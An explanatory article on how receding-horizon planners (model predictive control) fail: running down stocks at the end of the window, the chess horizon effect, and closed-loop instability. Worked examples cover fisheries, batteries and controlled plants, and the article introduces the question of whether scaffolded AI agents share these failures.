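# Failures of receding-horizon planning and whether AI agents share them

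## What is receding-horizon planning?

Receding-horizon planning is a way to make a long series of decisions when nobody can work out the whole series in advance. The planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead, finds the best course of action over those steps, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from its new position. The horizon is the last step the planner considers, and it moves forward with every action, so it always stays the same distance away. Control engineers call the method model predictive control (MPC), and production planners usually call it rolling-horizon planning. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to the operations research and optimal control of the 1960s and 1970s, and the name to chemical process control.

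Refineries and chemical plants have relied on receding-horizon planning since the 1980s. It fails in some characteristic ways even when the calculations are correct, because each plan can be the best possible one for its window while the sequence of first steps taken from those plans goes wrong. AI agents that work through long tasks also act, look at the result and decide again. Whether they fail in the same ways depends on how closely they resemble the planner in the theory.

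### The planning loop

The loop runs as follows.

1. Observe the present state of the system: the temperatures in a reactor, the position of a robot arm, the stock in a warehouse.
2. Using a model of how each action changes the state, find the sequence of N actions with the lowest total cost.
3. Carry out the first action of that sequence and discard the rest.
4. Move the window one step forward and start again.

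The mathematics is all in the second step. In the notation of Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, a standard textbook, slightly simplified, the planner chooses the actions u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1) so as to minimise

> ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N))

subject to

> x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)),  (x(k), u(k)) in Z,  x(N) in T.

x(k) is the state k steps from now, and x(0) is the state just observed. The model f takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The horizon length N is the number of steps over which the planner scores a plan. The stage cost ℓ is the penalty for each step within the horizon, for instance the distance of a temperature from its target plus the energy spent on heating. (A reward is a negative cost.) Z is the set of permitted combinations of state and action, which excludes, for example, opening a valve past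 its limit.

The remaining two symbols concern the end of the plan. F is the terminal cost, a score for the state in which the plan ends, and it has to stand in for the cost of everything that comes later. T is the terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end in a state from which one can safely continue. A designer may leave out either or both.

Rawlings and his co-authors give an example small enough to work out by hand. The state x is a single number, the distance from a target at zero. Each action adds u to x, and u must lie between −1 and 1. The stage cost is ½(x² + u²), the terminal cost is ½x², there is no terminal constraint, and N is 2. From x = 10, the best plan is to move by −1 twice, to 9 and then to 8, at a total cost of 123.5. The planner makes the first move, arrives at 9, and solves the problem again. From any state, it moves three-fifths of the way to the target,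 but never by more than 1.

### Why plan this way, and who does

Most of these tasks have no natural end. A refinery should run well this week and every week after, so the ideal plan would minimize an infinite sum of stage costs. Rawlings and colleagues list three obstacles to solving this problem: the unknown is a whole function of time, the time interval never ends, and the cost usually has many local minima in which a search can get stuck. Dynamic programming, the classical alternative, finds the best action for every state and stores the results in a table. With ten state variables and a hundred levels for each, the table would need 10²⁰ entries. A receding-horizon planner computes only the entry for its current state.

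The other reason is that models are wrong and unexpected disturbances occur. Suppose that in the example the state is 1 and the planner moves by −0.6, expecting to reach 0.4, but a disturbance leaves the state at 0.7. A planner committed to its original sequence would move next by −0.2, while one that observes the new state and replans would move by −0.42. In a perfectly predictable world, this correction would, in principle, be unnecessary.

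*Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2023) lists applications besides process plants in robotics, aerospace, autonomous driving, building heating and ventilation, water networks and power networks. In many of these, the target moves as electricity prices change or people enter and leave a building, so a plan made once would soon be out of date. Production planners similarly schedule the coming weeks, commit to the first week and revise the rest as orders arrive.

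Game programs have the same structure. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and other games, searches through moves and countermoves, and a neural network scores the positions where the search stops. The program plays one move, waits for the reply, and searches again. Bertsekas describes this as the usual MPC design, with the network serving as the terminal cost, and finds the same pattern in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s. Unlike the basic MPC problem, which involves only a model, chess also involves an opponent who chooses moves against the program.

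### The plan and the closed loop

The planner executes only the first step of each plan before making a new one. The resulting sequence of steps is called the closed loop, and it can differ from every plan made along the way even if nothing unexpected happens.

In the small example, the best two-step plan from x = 1 is to move by −0.6 and then by −0.2, which would take the state to 0.4 and then to 0.2. The planner makes the first move and arrives at 0.4, as predicted. It then plans two steps ahead again, although only one step remained in the old plan. The best first move is now −0.24, which takes the state to 0.16 instead of 0.2. The planner has abandoned its earlier plan without learning anything new, which is the definition of time inconsistency. In this example the effect is harmless, even slightly beneficial.

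There would have been no such change with a fixed end date, because the time left shrinks with every step. A project due on 30 June, for example, has ninety days left, then eighty-nine. After the first move, a planner with a fixed end date has one step left, and its best move from 0.4 is −0.2, as it had planned. When the model is exact, replanning towards a fixed end date confirms the old plan or finds another equally good one. A receding horizon adds a new final step each time the planner replans, which can change which move is best.

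With a fixed end date, the best action depends on both the state and the time left, so the same state can call for different actions early on and near the end. With a receding horizon, the time left is always N, so the same state always gets the same action as long as the model and the objective do not change. Rawlings and colleagues point out that the resulting rule is therefore not optimal for any fixed interval. It is also not optimal, in general, for the endless problem. It is a substitute for the endless solution, and its quality depends largely on how the planner scores the state at the end of its window.

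### The value function

The ideal score is the value function. Written V(x), it is the best total score obtainable from state x onward, which in terms of costs means the lowest possible sum over the whole endless future. It satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

> V(x) = the minimum over u of [ ℓ(x, u) + V(f(x, u)) ].

In words, the best total from here is the cost of one step plus the best total from wherever that step leads, with the step chosen to minimise the sum. The V on the right-hand side can be expanded in the same way until there are N stage costs followed by V(x(N)), which is exactly the planner's problem with V as the terminal cost. The minimum is V(x) for every N, so the length of the window makes no difference. Grüne (2007), in *Analysis and design of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes*, states that if the value function is known, minimising the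 stage costs plus the value of the final state gives an optimal rule for the endless problem, whatever the length of the plan.

In the example, let the terminal cost be ½Kx² for some number K, close to the target where the limit on u does not matter. A one-step planner then moves by −Kx/(1+K), and each extra step of horizon has the effect of replacing K with 1 + K/(1+K). The value function corresponds to the K that this replacement leaves unchanged, which is (1+√5)/2, or about 1.618. The first moves from x = 1 are as follows.

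| Horizon length N | No terminal cost | Terminal cost ½x² | Value function as terminal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.500 | −0.618 |
| 2 | −0.500 | −0.600 | −0.618 |
| 3 | −0.600 | −0.615 | −0.618 |
| 4 | −0.615 | −0.618 | −0.618 |

If the terminal cost is the value function, one step of lookahead is enough. With no terminal cost, the one-step planner never moves, because moving has an immediate cost and its benefit falls outside the planning window. The rough guess ½x² works well with two or more steps of lookahead. Following the two-step rule forever from x = 1 gives a total cost of 0.8095, compared with an optimum of 0.8090.

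A longer window makes up for a poor terminal cost here, and Bertsekas cites a more general result. If there are finitely many states and actions, and later costs are discounted by a constant factor per step, a long enough window yields an optimal rule whatever the terminal cost. The required window may be far longer than anyone can compute.

Receding-horizon planning can fail even in the ideal case. Bertsekas and Grüne both assume that stage costs are never negative. If a task instead offers a reward that keeps its full value however long the planner waits, then waiting and collecting are tied at every step, and a planner that breaks ties in favour of waiting will never collect the reward.

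For most real problems nobody knows V, since finding it is as hard as solving the endless problem, so the planner needs a substitute. Grüne studies the simplest one, which is to cut the sum off after N steps and score the final state at zero. Others use a formula that is accurate near the target, the cost of continuing with some simple rule known to work, or a trained network like AlphaZero's. A terminal constraint serves a related purpose, and some combinations of terminal cost and constraint have been proven to make the closed loop behave well. The planner's failures come from the substitute, apart from the tie just described and errors in the model or the search.

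### Two kinds of AI agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's main textbook, by Sutton and Barto, describes an agent that tries to maximise the total reward it receives from a complex, uncertain environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and returns an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Many methods also learn an estimate of the value function and use it in place of the rewards from the unseen rest of an episode, which is called bootstrapping. This estimate plays the same role as F in the planning formula and can be wrong in the same way. Some of these agents, such as AlphaZero, search ahead before they act. Others simply apply the policy, and any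 foresight they have comes from training.

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text, answering one prompt at a time with no memory between calls. A scaffold turns it into an agent. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies instructions, tools, memory and a loop. In the loop, the model writes a request to run a command or search the web, and the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools and formats and calls the part that runs the loop the "harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms, and this broader sense is convenient for discussing planning. The loop looks much like observing, acting and replanning, but it doesn't specify a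 horizon length or a stage cost. What horizon such an agent has, if any, is an empirical question.

The context window, which is easily confused with the planning window, is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once, including the response it is writing. It is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for recent Claude models. The context window limits how much of the past an agent can use, whereas N limits how much of the future a planner scores. When an agent replans, an earlier plan can guide it only if some record of that plan is still in the window. When the window fills up, the scaffold usually replaces the history with a summary. Cabral (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, let models decide when and what to condense. GPT 6.1's score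 on a test of document research, with a context window of only 32,000 tokens, rose from 21% to 56%.

### Three failures

Control theorists, operations researchers and researchers who study ideal agents have each described how a planner can fail when it ignores what comes after its window or gives it the wrong weight. In end-of-horizon exploitation, the planner gains inside the window by causing losses after it. In instability, the controlled system moves away from the goal or never settles, even though each plan is optimal for its window. In endless deferral, every plan reaches the goal at some later step, but each replanning pushes that step back, so the planner never reaches the goal.

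## Why does a plan with an end run down what it leaves behind?

End-of-horizon exploitation is the easiest of these failures to explain. A planner that scores only N steps gains nothing by leaving anything for step N+1. If fuel left at the end of the window adds nothing to the score, the best plan burns all of it, as long as burning it brings some benefit. The cause is terminal-state neglect, a missing or wrong weight on the plan's final state. The damage depends on how much of the end of the plan the planner actually carries out.

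### A stock that grows by 20% a step

Take a stock x, which could be timber, fish or money. At each step the planner consumes an amount c, and whatever remains grows by 20%:

> x(k+1) = 1.2 (x(k) − c(k)).

The reward for each step is log c, where c is the amount consumed in that step. Every doubling of consumption therefore adds the same reward, and consuming nothing gives a reward of minus infinity. The planner maximises the sum of these rewards over N steps, with no terminal value for what is left at the end.

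The solution is easiest to find by working backwards. In the last step, saving is worthless, so the planner consumes everything. With two steps left, it maximises log c + log(1.2(x − c)) by consuming half. With k steps left, the same reasoning gives x/k. The growth rate doesn't affect the answer, because a factor of 1.2 inside a logarithm only adds a constant. A planner with an N-step plan therefore consumes x/N in the first step and whatever is left in the last.

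For N = 5 and a stock of 100, the plan and the closed loop look like this.

| Step | Stock in the plan | Consumption in the plan | Stock in the closed loop | Consumption in the closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 96 | 24 | 96 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 86.4 | 28.8 | 92.2 | 18.4 |
| 4 | 69.1 | 34.6 | 88.5 | 17.7 |
| 5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 84.9 | 17.0 |
| After | 0 | | 81.5 | |

In the closed loop, the planner always has five steps left, so it consumes a fifth of the stock at each step and never reaches the final step, where it would consume everything left. The stock still shrinks, because each step multiplies it by 1.2(1 − 1/N), which is 0.96 for N = 5. After 50 steps, about 13% remains. With N = 6 the factor is exactly 1 and the stock stays constant, and with N = 10 the factor is 1.08 and the stock grows. The ten-step planner consumes only 10 at first, but from the seventh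 step it consumes more than the five-step planner, and after 50 steps it consumes about 470 a step, compared with 2.6.

The stock declines here only because the plan omits a terminal value. If the five-step planner scored its final stock at log x, it would consume x/6 and the stock would hold steady.

Impatience would produce the same behaviour. A planner with an endless horizon that discounts each later step by a constant factor β consumes a fraction 1 − β of its stock at each step. With β = 0.8 that is one fifth, the same as the five-step planner. Someone who saw only the consumption could not tell whether the planner had a short window or a strong preference for the present, and so would not know whether the planner's owner wanted the decline or it was a mistake.

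With a fixed end date, the planner actually carries out the binge. If it has 50 steps until a date after which nothing counts, it consumes a fiftieth of the stock, then a forty-ninth of what it has at the next step, and so on. The stock starts at 100 and grows as long as more than six steps remain, reaching about 36,600. It then falls, and the planner consumes the remaining 15,200 or so in the last step. Using up the stock is right if the date is a real end, as it is for a company winding up its business, and is a mistake only if somebody needs the stock afterward.

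### The turnpike and the leaving arc

Economists noticed that optimal plans for quite different problems have a common shape. A long plan first moves towards the best steady state, stays near it for most of the time, and may leave it towards the end. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) traces this observation to Frank Ramsey in 1928 and John von Neumann in 1938. The name "turnpike" comes from a 1958 comparison with a toll road, which is worth taking on a long enough journey even if it means a detour at either end.

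Formally, a problem has the turnpike property if, for any tolerance ε, the number of steps that an optimal plan spends further than ε from the steady state stays below some bound, and this bound does not depend on the length of the plan. A stronger version limits the distance from the steady state at step t of an N-step plan:

> distance ≤ C (ρ^t + ρ^(N−t)), with C > 0 and 0 ≤ ρ < 1.

The first term shrinks as the plan moves away from its start, and the second grows as it nears its end. With C = 1, ρ = 0.5 and N = 40, the distance halfway through is at most two millionths. Doubling N lengthens the middle and leaves the two ends unchanged. *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control* (2014) attributes this to the geometry of the optimality conditions, for which the steady state is a saddle point. Some directions lead into a saddle point and others lead out, so a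 long trajectory has to arrive along the first kind and leave along the second.

The last part of the plan is the leaving arc, and it is where exploitation takes place. Faulwasser and Grüne illustrate it with a fish-harvest problem from 1973. The state x is the density of fish in some habitat and u is the fishing rate. With their parameters, the planner minimises

> the integral of x + 2u − 2xu over the planning period

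subject to

> dx/dt = x(5 − x − u),  0 ≤ u ≤ 5,  x ≥ 0.1.

The catch, xu, sells at a price of 2, fishing effort costs 2 per unit, and the term x is a charge on the stock. Without fishing, the density would settle at 5. The best steady state has a density of 2.75, a fishing rate of 2.25, and a profit of 5.125 per unit of time.

Faulwasser and Grüne solve the problem from starting densities of 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5, over periods of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. From 0.5, the planner does not fish until the density reaches 2.75. From 4.5, it fishes at the maximum rate until the density falls to 2.75. All three plans then stay at this steady state until about 0.23 units of time before the end, when the fishing rate jumps to 5 and the density drops to about 1.68. The fleet earns about 2.1 in that last stretch, compared with 1.2 at the sustainable rate. Rebuilding the stock afterwards would cost about 1.3 in lost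 profit, more than the extra 0.9 earned, but the plan doesn't include that loss because it falls after the end of the period.

The shadow price of fish explains when the planner starts to run down the stock. The shadow price of a state, which control theorists call the adjoint or costate, is how much the best remaining score would improve with one more unit of it. At the steady state, the shadow price of fish is about 1.27, equal to what a unit of catch earns after the cost of effort, so the planner gains nothing by catching slightly more or less. Fish left in the water at the end of the plan earn nothing, so the shadow price must be zero there. It falls to zero over the leaving arc, and as soon as it is below what a unit of catch earns, the planner fishes as hard as it can. In the stock example, the shadow price with k steps left is k/x, so the whole stock is worth k. This value falls from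 5 to 0 over the five-step plan but is 5 at every step in the closed loop.

Overfishing is only one way for a plan to end. In a second version of the problem, Faulwasser and Grüne use a quadratic stage cost and a terminal cost of −½x², which rewards a large final stock. At the new steady state, a density of about 3.64, an extra unit of fish is worth about 1 in future costs, but the terminal cost rewards it at about 3.6. The plan therefore ends by building up fish above the steady state, which raises the running cost. A third version has no terminal cost but a terminal constraint that sets the final density at 3, so the plan leaves the steady state at 3.64 to meet it. A leaving arc appears whenever the end conditions do not match the steady state, either in the state itself or in its shadow price. The most common mismatch is giving the final state no value, but too high a value also distorts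 the plan.

### When the moving window prevents the binge

The leaving arc does no harm if it lies entirely in the part of the plan that the planner discards. A fleet that starts at the steady state and replans continuously with a window longer than 0.23 will stay there forever, even though each of its plans ends with a burst of overfishing.

With a shorter window, the leaving arc includes the first action. For a window of 0.1, the density settles near 1.63 and the profit is about 2.6 per unit of time, half of the 5.1 that the fishery could sustain. As the window shrinks towards zero, the planner fishes whenever the catch covers the effort. The density then settles at 1, and the fishery makes a steady loss of 1 per unit of time.

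Faulwasser and Grüne show that where the exponential turnpike property holds, the influence of the end conditions fades exponentially towards the start of the plan. For some of these problems, the influence of calculation errors fades in the same way. In a test on heating a plate, Grüne and his colleagues computed the later part of each plan on a much coarser grid, which had very little effect on the part the controller used.

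In the stock example, the effect of the window's end on the first step fades only as 1/N, so no finite window removes it entirely. Very long windows also cause a problem, because the first step x/N shrinks towards zero and the planner comes close to putting off its consumption for ever.

### Stores that are empty at midnight

Operators of batteries and reservoirs face this problem every day. A battery or reservoir runs for years, but its schedule usually covers only a day or two, and energy left at the end counts for nothing unless the modeller gives it a value. Grinold (1983), in *Model Building Techniques for the Correction of End Effects*, compared four ways of reducing such "end effects" in planning models. He judged one the best but warned that it was not simple.

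*Rolling-Horizon Optimization*, a worked example in the documentation of the widely used power-system modelling program PyPSA, shows the size of the effect. A company needs a constant 25 MW. It owns a 200 MW wind farm and a battery that can deliver 20 MW for eight hours, and it can buy grid power at €150 per MWh. The example covers three days in March, with strong wind at first and little at the end. A single plan for all three days costs about €48,600. The example compares this with plans that cover only part of the period, have perfect forecasts within their window, and give stored energy no value.

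| Window (hours) | Hours carried out before replanning | Grid electricity (MWh) | Extra cost (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 72 | 324 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 486 | 24,370 |
| 24 | 24 | 377 | 7,980 |
| 24 | 22 | 395 | 10,740 |
| 28 | 24 | 366 | 6,260 |
| 36 | 24 | 366 | 6,260 |
| 48 | 24 | 366 | 6,260 |

The 12-hour planner empties the battery every 12 hours and pays 50% more than a planner that can see all three days. It empties the battery because it carries out each plan in full, including the leaving arc, the final stretch in which the plan uses up whatever charge is left. Planning further ahead than the planner acts reduces the cost, but not steadily. Discarding the last two hours of a 24-hour plan raises the cost here, because the planner then charges less on the second day. Even with a 48-hour window, the extra cost is 13%, since the best times to charge and discharge are more than 48 hours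 apart. These results come from one battery over three days with an unusually convenient change in the weather, so the percentages are weak evidence about other systems.

In *Stochastic programming of energy system operations considering terminal energy storage levels*, Ikonen, Han and colleagues used real prices and weather to simulate a solar plant with a battery in Bavaria over 14 days in the summer of 2022. Each plan covered one day and considered 100 scenarios for that day's sunshine. When they assigned no value to energy left at the end of the day, every plan finished with the battery at its minimum charge, and in some of the 100 scenarios the plant left solar power unused because storing it would have cost something. Valuing the leftover energy at the highest price predicted for the next day raised profits by 11.7% for the smallest battery and 18.7% for the largest. Part of the gain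 came from avoiding penalties, because a fuller battery also protected the plant when there was less sun than forecast.

A planner with little foresight can still be very careful with its stock if its plan accounts for the future beyond what it can foresee. Schmidt (2025), in *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight*, models a European power system that runs on wind, sun and hydrogen storage over one year in monthly steps. Without an end condition, he notes, the planner would empty the store in the last month, though the year is meant to stand for many similar years. He therefore imposes a heavy penalty if the store finishes below its starting level, which he describes as a coarse approximation to the value of stored energy. With this penalty, the planner keeps more in reserve when the weather is known only one month ahead than when it is known for the whole year,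 because it has to be ready for a calm, cold winter.

Modellers still handle the end of the window in different ways. *Can Optimal Dispatch Models Recreate Reality?* (2026) simulates European electricity in two-week windows without overlap, so the model carries out each plan to its last day. *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* (2026) instead assigns a value to stored energy at the end of the horizon.

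*How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact test of whether a planning window is long enough when the plan puts no value on what is left in the store. The planner solves its problem twice, once with the store forced to end the window as empty as possible and once as full as possible. If both plans leave the same amount in the store at the end of the part that the operator will carry out, nothing that happens after the window can change the decision; if the amounts differ, the window is too short.

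Prat and colleagues ran the test on Danish electricity prices from late 2024, with operators who commit to 24 hours at a time. A 48-hour window, which is a common choice, was often too short for batteries that take about half a day to fill, and always too short for stores that take about two days. The longest window any store needed was 410 hours, or about 17 days, and the length needed varied greatly from day to day.

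Sometimes no planning window is long enough to settle today's decision. Suppose an energy store loses 19% of the energy in a full cycle of charging and discharging, today's price is 100, and every later price lies between 81 and 100. If the store must end up empty, today is the best day to sell. If it must end up full, selling today is a mistake, because buying the energy back would cost more than the sale brought in. This holds for a window of any length, so the right decision depends entirely on what the energy is worth at the end, which can't be learned from a longer forecast.

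### Pushing a loss over the horizon

A planner can also exploit the end of its window by delaying something bad until after it. The best-known cases come from chess. Berliner named this behavior the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) and described it more fully in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974).

A chess program of that time searched a fixed number of plies (moves by one side) and then scored the position, mostly by counting the pieces. If the search stopped right after a queen captured a defended rook, the count included the captured rook but not the coming loss of the queen. Programmers responded with quiescence search, in which the program keeps examining captures after the main search reaches its limit and scores the position only when no profitable capture remains. In terms of the planning problem, this improves the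 terminal cost by applying it only to settled states.

Berliner showed how a program can still miss a loss. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) gives his example in modern notation. A black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black traps it by advancing another pawn to c4. White will lose the bishop whatever happens. A program that searches three plies considers the line 1.Bb3 c4, finds in its quiescence search that the bishop is lost, and looks for a better move.

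The program finds 1.e5, a pawn advance that attacks a knight. Black's best reply is to take the pawn with 1...dxe5, and White then plays 2.Bb3 on the third ply. The quiescence search examines only captures, and none of them wins the bishop, because the move that traps it is a quiet pawn push. The program therefore scores the line as saving a bishop in exchange for a pawn, and plays 1.e5.

After Black takes the pawn, the window has moved two plies forward and the threat to the bishop is back. The program now finds 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, which gives up a rook for a bishop and again pushes the loss beyond the window. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, turning a position where they were well ahead into a hopeless one.

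The moving window doesn't help here, because the sacrifice that delays a loss comes at the beginning of the plan, so the program carries it out. The fishing fleet's binge comes at the end, where replanning discards it. Suppose that a loss of L is about to happen and that sacrificing d will push it just past the window. The planner makes the sacrifice whenever d is less than L, then faces the same choice at the next step and does it again. After m steps it has lost md and still faces the loss of L. If it sacrifices four pawns, worth 1 each, to delay losing a bishop worth 3, it loses 7 in total. With a fixed end date, the first sacrifices might have been sensible, since a loss delayed past a real end never happens.

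The losses could be large. In a position from ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (2)*, Black wins easily by bringing up the king. Some programs of 1983 instead gave up six pawns one after another, the last of them just promoted to a queen, to delay a single white pawn, and were eventually checkmated. Friedel describes another position in which Black could lose a rook and still win. The programs gave up four pawns trying to save the rook and reached a draw. Modern programs solve that position in a second or two.

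Searching deeper postpones the problem without removing its cause. One early remedy was to extend the most promising line by two plies and check that the threat was gone. Berliner pointed out that this catches threats that take one move to carry out but misses those that take two. UC Irvine's course page *ICS 180, Winter 1999* describes the same fault in an eight-ply search. Black has a trapped bishop that White needs eight plies to capture, and the program pushes a pawn with check to delay the capture instead of trading the bishop for pawns while it can. Berliner's own answer was to apply the same rules in the quiescence search as in the main search, so that the program could not lose track of a quiet threat when it switched from one to the other. The Chess Programming Wiki quotes the computer scientist Tony Marsland, who in 1992 still called the effect an unresolved defect of chess programs.

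Berliner also described an opposite case, the positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a gain too early. In one of his endgames, White has a pawn close to promotion. Two quiet bishop moves would force it through to become a queen, but this takes longer than the three plies the program searches. The program pushes the pawn at once and lets Black give up a knight for it, because a knight is the most it can win within three plies. The pawn is a stock, like the timber or the fish. Berliner compares it to money in the bank, which a player should not spend before looking at the various ways to spend it.

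## How can a controller that plans optimally at every step be unstable?

A planner can do badly even when there is no stock to run down and no loss to put off. Much of control engineering is about bringing a system, called the plant, to a target and keeping it there, and an unstable controller fails at this. The usual cause is again terminal-state neglect, but here the plan leaves the plant in a state from which it is hard to return to the target.

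### A state that triples

Take a state x that triples at every step unless the controller acts:

> x(k+1) = 3x(k) + u(k), with stage cost x² + u².

The target is zero, there is no limit on u, and the plan gives no weight to its final state. To find the best action, suppose that everything after the present step will cost P times the square of the next state. The controller then minimises

> x² + u² + P(3x + u)².

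Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −3Px/(1 + P). The next state is therefore 3x/(1 + P), and the total cost is P′x², where

> P′ = 1 + 9P/(1 + P).

P starts at 0 because an empty plan has zero cost, and each application of the formula adds one step to the front of the plan. The values are 0, 1, 5.5, 8.6, 9.06 and so on, converging to 9.11, the value for an infinite horizon. A controller with horizon N uses the value after N − 1 applications, because the remaining step is the one it is about to take.

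| Horizon length N | P | Factor by which x changes per step | x after five steps, from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 243 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.46 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Endless | 9.11 | 0.30 | 0.002 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the state grows without limit, even though the two-step controller makes no calculation errors. From x = 1, it could bring the state straight to zero at a cost of 10 (1 for the present state and 9 for the push). Instead it pushes by −1.5, which takes the state to 1.5, and plans no push for the second step, for a total cost of only 5.5. This plan ends at x = 4.5. Bringing the state back from there would cost about 184 even with perfect control, but the plan's total leaves this out. The controller replans at 1.5 instead of continuing to 4.5, but it makes the same choice there, so the state grows by half with each step.

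The three-step controller also plans to let the state grow at the end. Its first plan takes the state from 1 to 0.46, 0.69 and 2.08. Replanning discards the later part of each plan, so the state instead goes to 0.46, 0.21 and 0.10, and the total cost is only 4% above the optimum.

How long the horizon must be depends on how heavily control is penalized. If the stage cost is x² + ru², the two-step controller is stable for any r below ½, because the penalty is then small enough for the reduction in state cost within the horizon to justify a stabilizing push. With r = 100, the controller needs five steps. Westenbroek, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this for a class of unstable plants in continuous time in *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control*. If the control penalty stays above some level, there is a minimum horizon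 below which the controller fails.

They also point out that the repeated formula for P is value iteration, a standard dynamic programming method that improves an estimate of the value function round by round. Stopping value iteration after N rounds gives the same controller as planning N steps ahead, so the controller is unstable in the same cases.

### Stable plants and longer horizons

In the scalar example, the plant is unstable without control, and each extra step of horizon improves the controller. When the state has more than one component, the controller can destabilize a plant that was stable on its own, and a longer horizon doesn't always improve the controller.

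*Stability and performance analysis of NMPC* (Köhler, Zeilinger and Grüne, 2021) simulates a chain of six equal masses joined by springs and dampers. A spring ties the first mass to a wall, and the controller pushes or pulls the last mass with a limited force. Without control, the chain comes to rest, and even its slowest motion shrinks by about 6% per step. The stage cost is the squared position of the first mass, plus very small penalties on the whole state (weight 0.0001) and on the force (weight 0.00001).

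| Horizon length N | Closed loop |
|---|---|
| 2 | Unstable |
| 3 | Stable near the target |
| 4 | Unstable |
| 5 | Unstable |

A one-step controller would also be stable. Like any one-step planner without a terminal cost, it would never act here, and the chain would settle by itself. Lengthening the horizon from one step to two, or from three to four, therefore makes a stable closed loop unstable, even though the model is exact and the controller solves the planning problem exactly at every step.

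The scalar example cannot show this because its closed loop depends on a single number, P, which only grows as the horizon lengthens. With several state variables, P becomes a matrix. The cost of the best plan still never falls as the horizon lengthens, but the controller's action depends on the relative sizes of the matrix's entries, which can shift in a harmful direction before they approach their final values. In the chain, a force on the last mass reaches the first only through the springs between them. Adding a step may extend the horizon far enough to include the useful part of that response but not the rebound.

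At first, the five-step controller's path is almost indistinguishable from the optimal one. Then small oscillations grow until the chain swings in a permanent cycle, with the force jumping between its two limits. Köhler, Zeilinger and Grüne remark that anyone who tuned the controller on short simulations might conclude that it was working well.

The effect has been known since at least 1999, when Primbs and his co-authors published a numerical example in which a longer horizon destabilised the loop. The overview by Köhler and colleagues cites this example and the chain as evidence that stability is not monotone in the horizon length N. An engineer who finds that N = 3 works therefore cannot assume that N = 4 will. Under standard conditions, and if the model is accurate, a long enough horizon does stabilise the plant, so the problem arises at intermediate horizons.

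Even this limited reassurance holds only if the controller finds the best plan each time. Most nonlinear planners search locally, improving a plan by small changes until no small change helps. *On the Stability of Nonlinear Receding Horizon Control* (2021) shows that this search can settle on plans that do not stabilise the plant, and that lengthening the horizon alone does not fix the problem.

### Plants that first move the wrong way

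Some systems respond to a steady push by moving first in one direction and then settling in the other. Suppose that a push of size u changes the measured output by +u immediately and by −2u one step later, and has no effect after that. A steady push of 1 then gives an output of 1 at the first step and −1 at every later step. If the controller stops pushing, the output returns to zero within two steps.

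The controller should keep the output at zero. If x is the previous push, the present output is u − 2x, and the stage cost is

> (u − 2x)² + ru².

Suppose the last push was 1. Its delayed effect of −2 is about to arrive, and a new push of 2 would cancel it exactly. That push then has a delayed effect of −4, which takes a push of 4 to cancel, and so on. The controller could instead stop pushing and accept one reading of −2, for a penalty of 4.

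If r is 0.01, cancelling for four steps takes pushes of 2, 4, 8 and 16, for a total cost of 3.4, which is less than 4. Cancelling for five steps costs 13.6. A four-step controller therefore keeps pushing harder, while a five-step controller backs down. The exact optimum mixes the two strategies, but it switches at the same horizon. The table gives the factor by which the push changes at each step of the closed loop.

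| Horizon length N | r = 2 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 1.19 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 1.93 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Here a small control penalty r makes short horizons unsafe, because the escalating inputs add little to the objective for longer. This happens even though a small penalty seems to favor accuracy and made short horizons safe in the scalar example. For any finite horizon, there is an r small enough that cancelling adds less than 4 to the objective over the whole window, so the closed loop diverges. For any fixed r above zero, a long enough horizon still stabilizes the loop.

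Control theorists call such plants non-minimum-phase. A plant's zero dynamics are the motions left inside it when the controller holds the output exactly at its target. These motions die out in a minimum-phase plant but not in a non-minimum-phase one, and in the example they are the doubling pushes. Westenbroek and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of continuous-time systems and any horizon, a small enough control penalty makes the closed loop stable if the zero dynamics die out exponentially and unstable if they grow exponentially. If the plant is also unstable on its own, the horizon must have some minimum length whatever the penalty, because a small penalty causes the escalation and a large one makes the control too weak.

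The four-tank plant is a physical example of how a controller without a terminal cost or constraint can fail on a plant that is stable by itself. Two pumps supply four water tanks, two above and two below. Each pump feeds one lower tank directly and also the upper tank on the other side, which drains into the other lower tank. If the pumps run at constant rates, all four levels settle. The plant became a standard example after Raff and his co-authors used it in a 2006 experimental study of stability.

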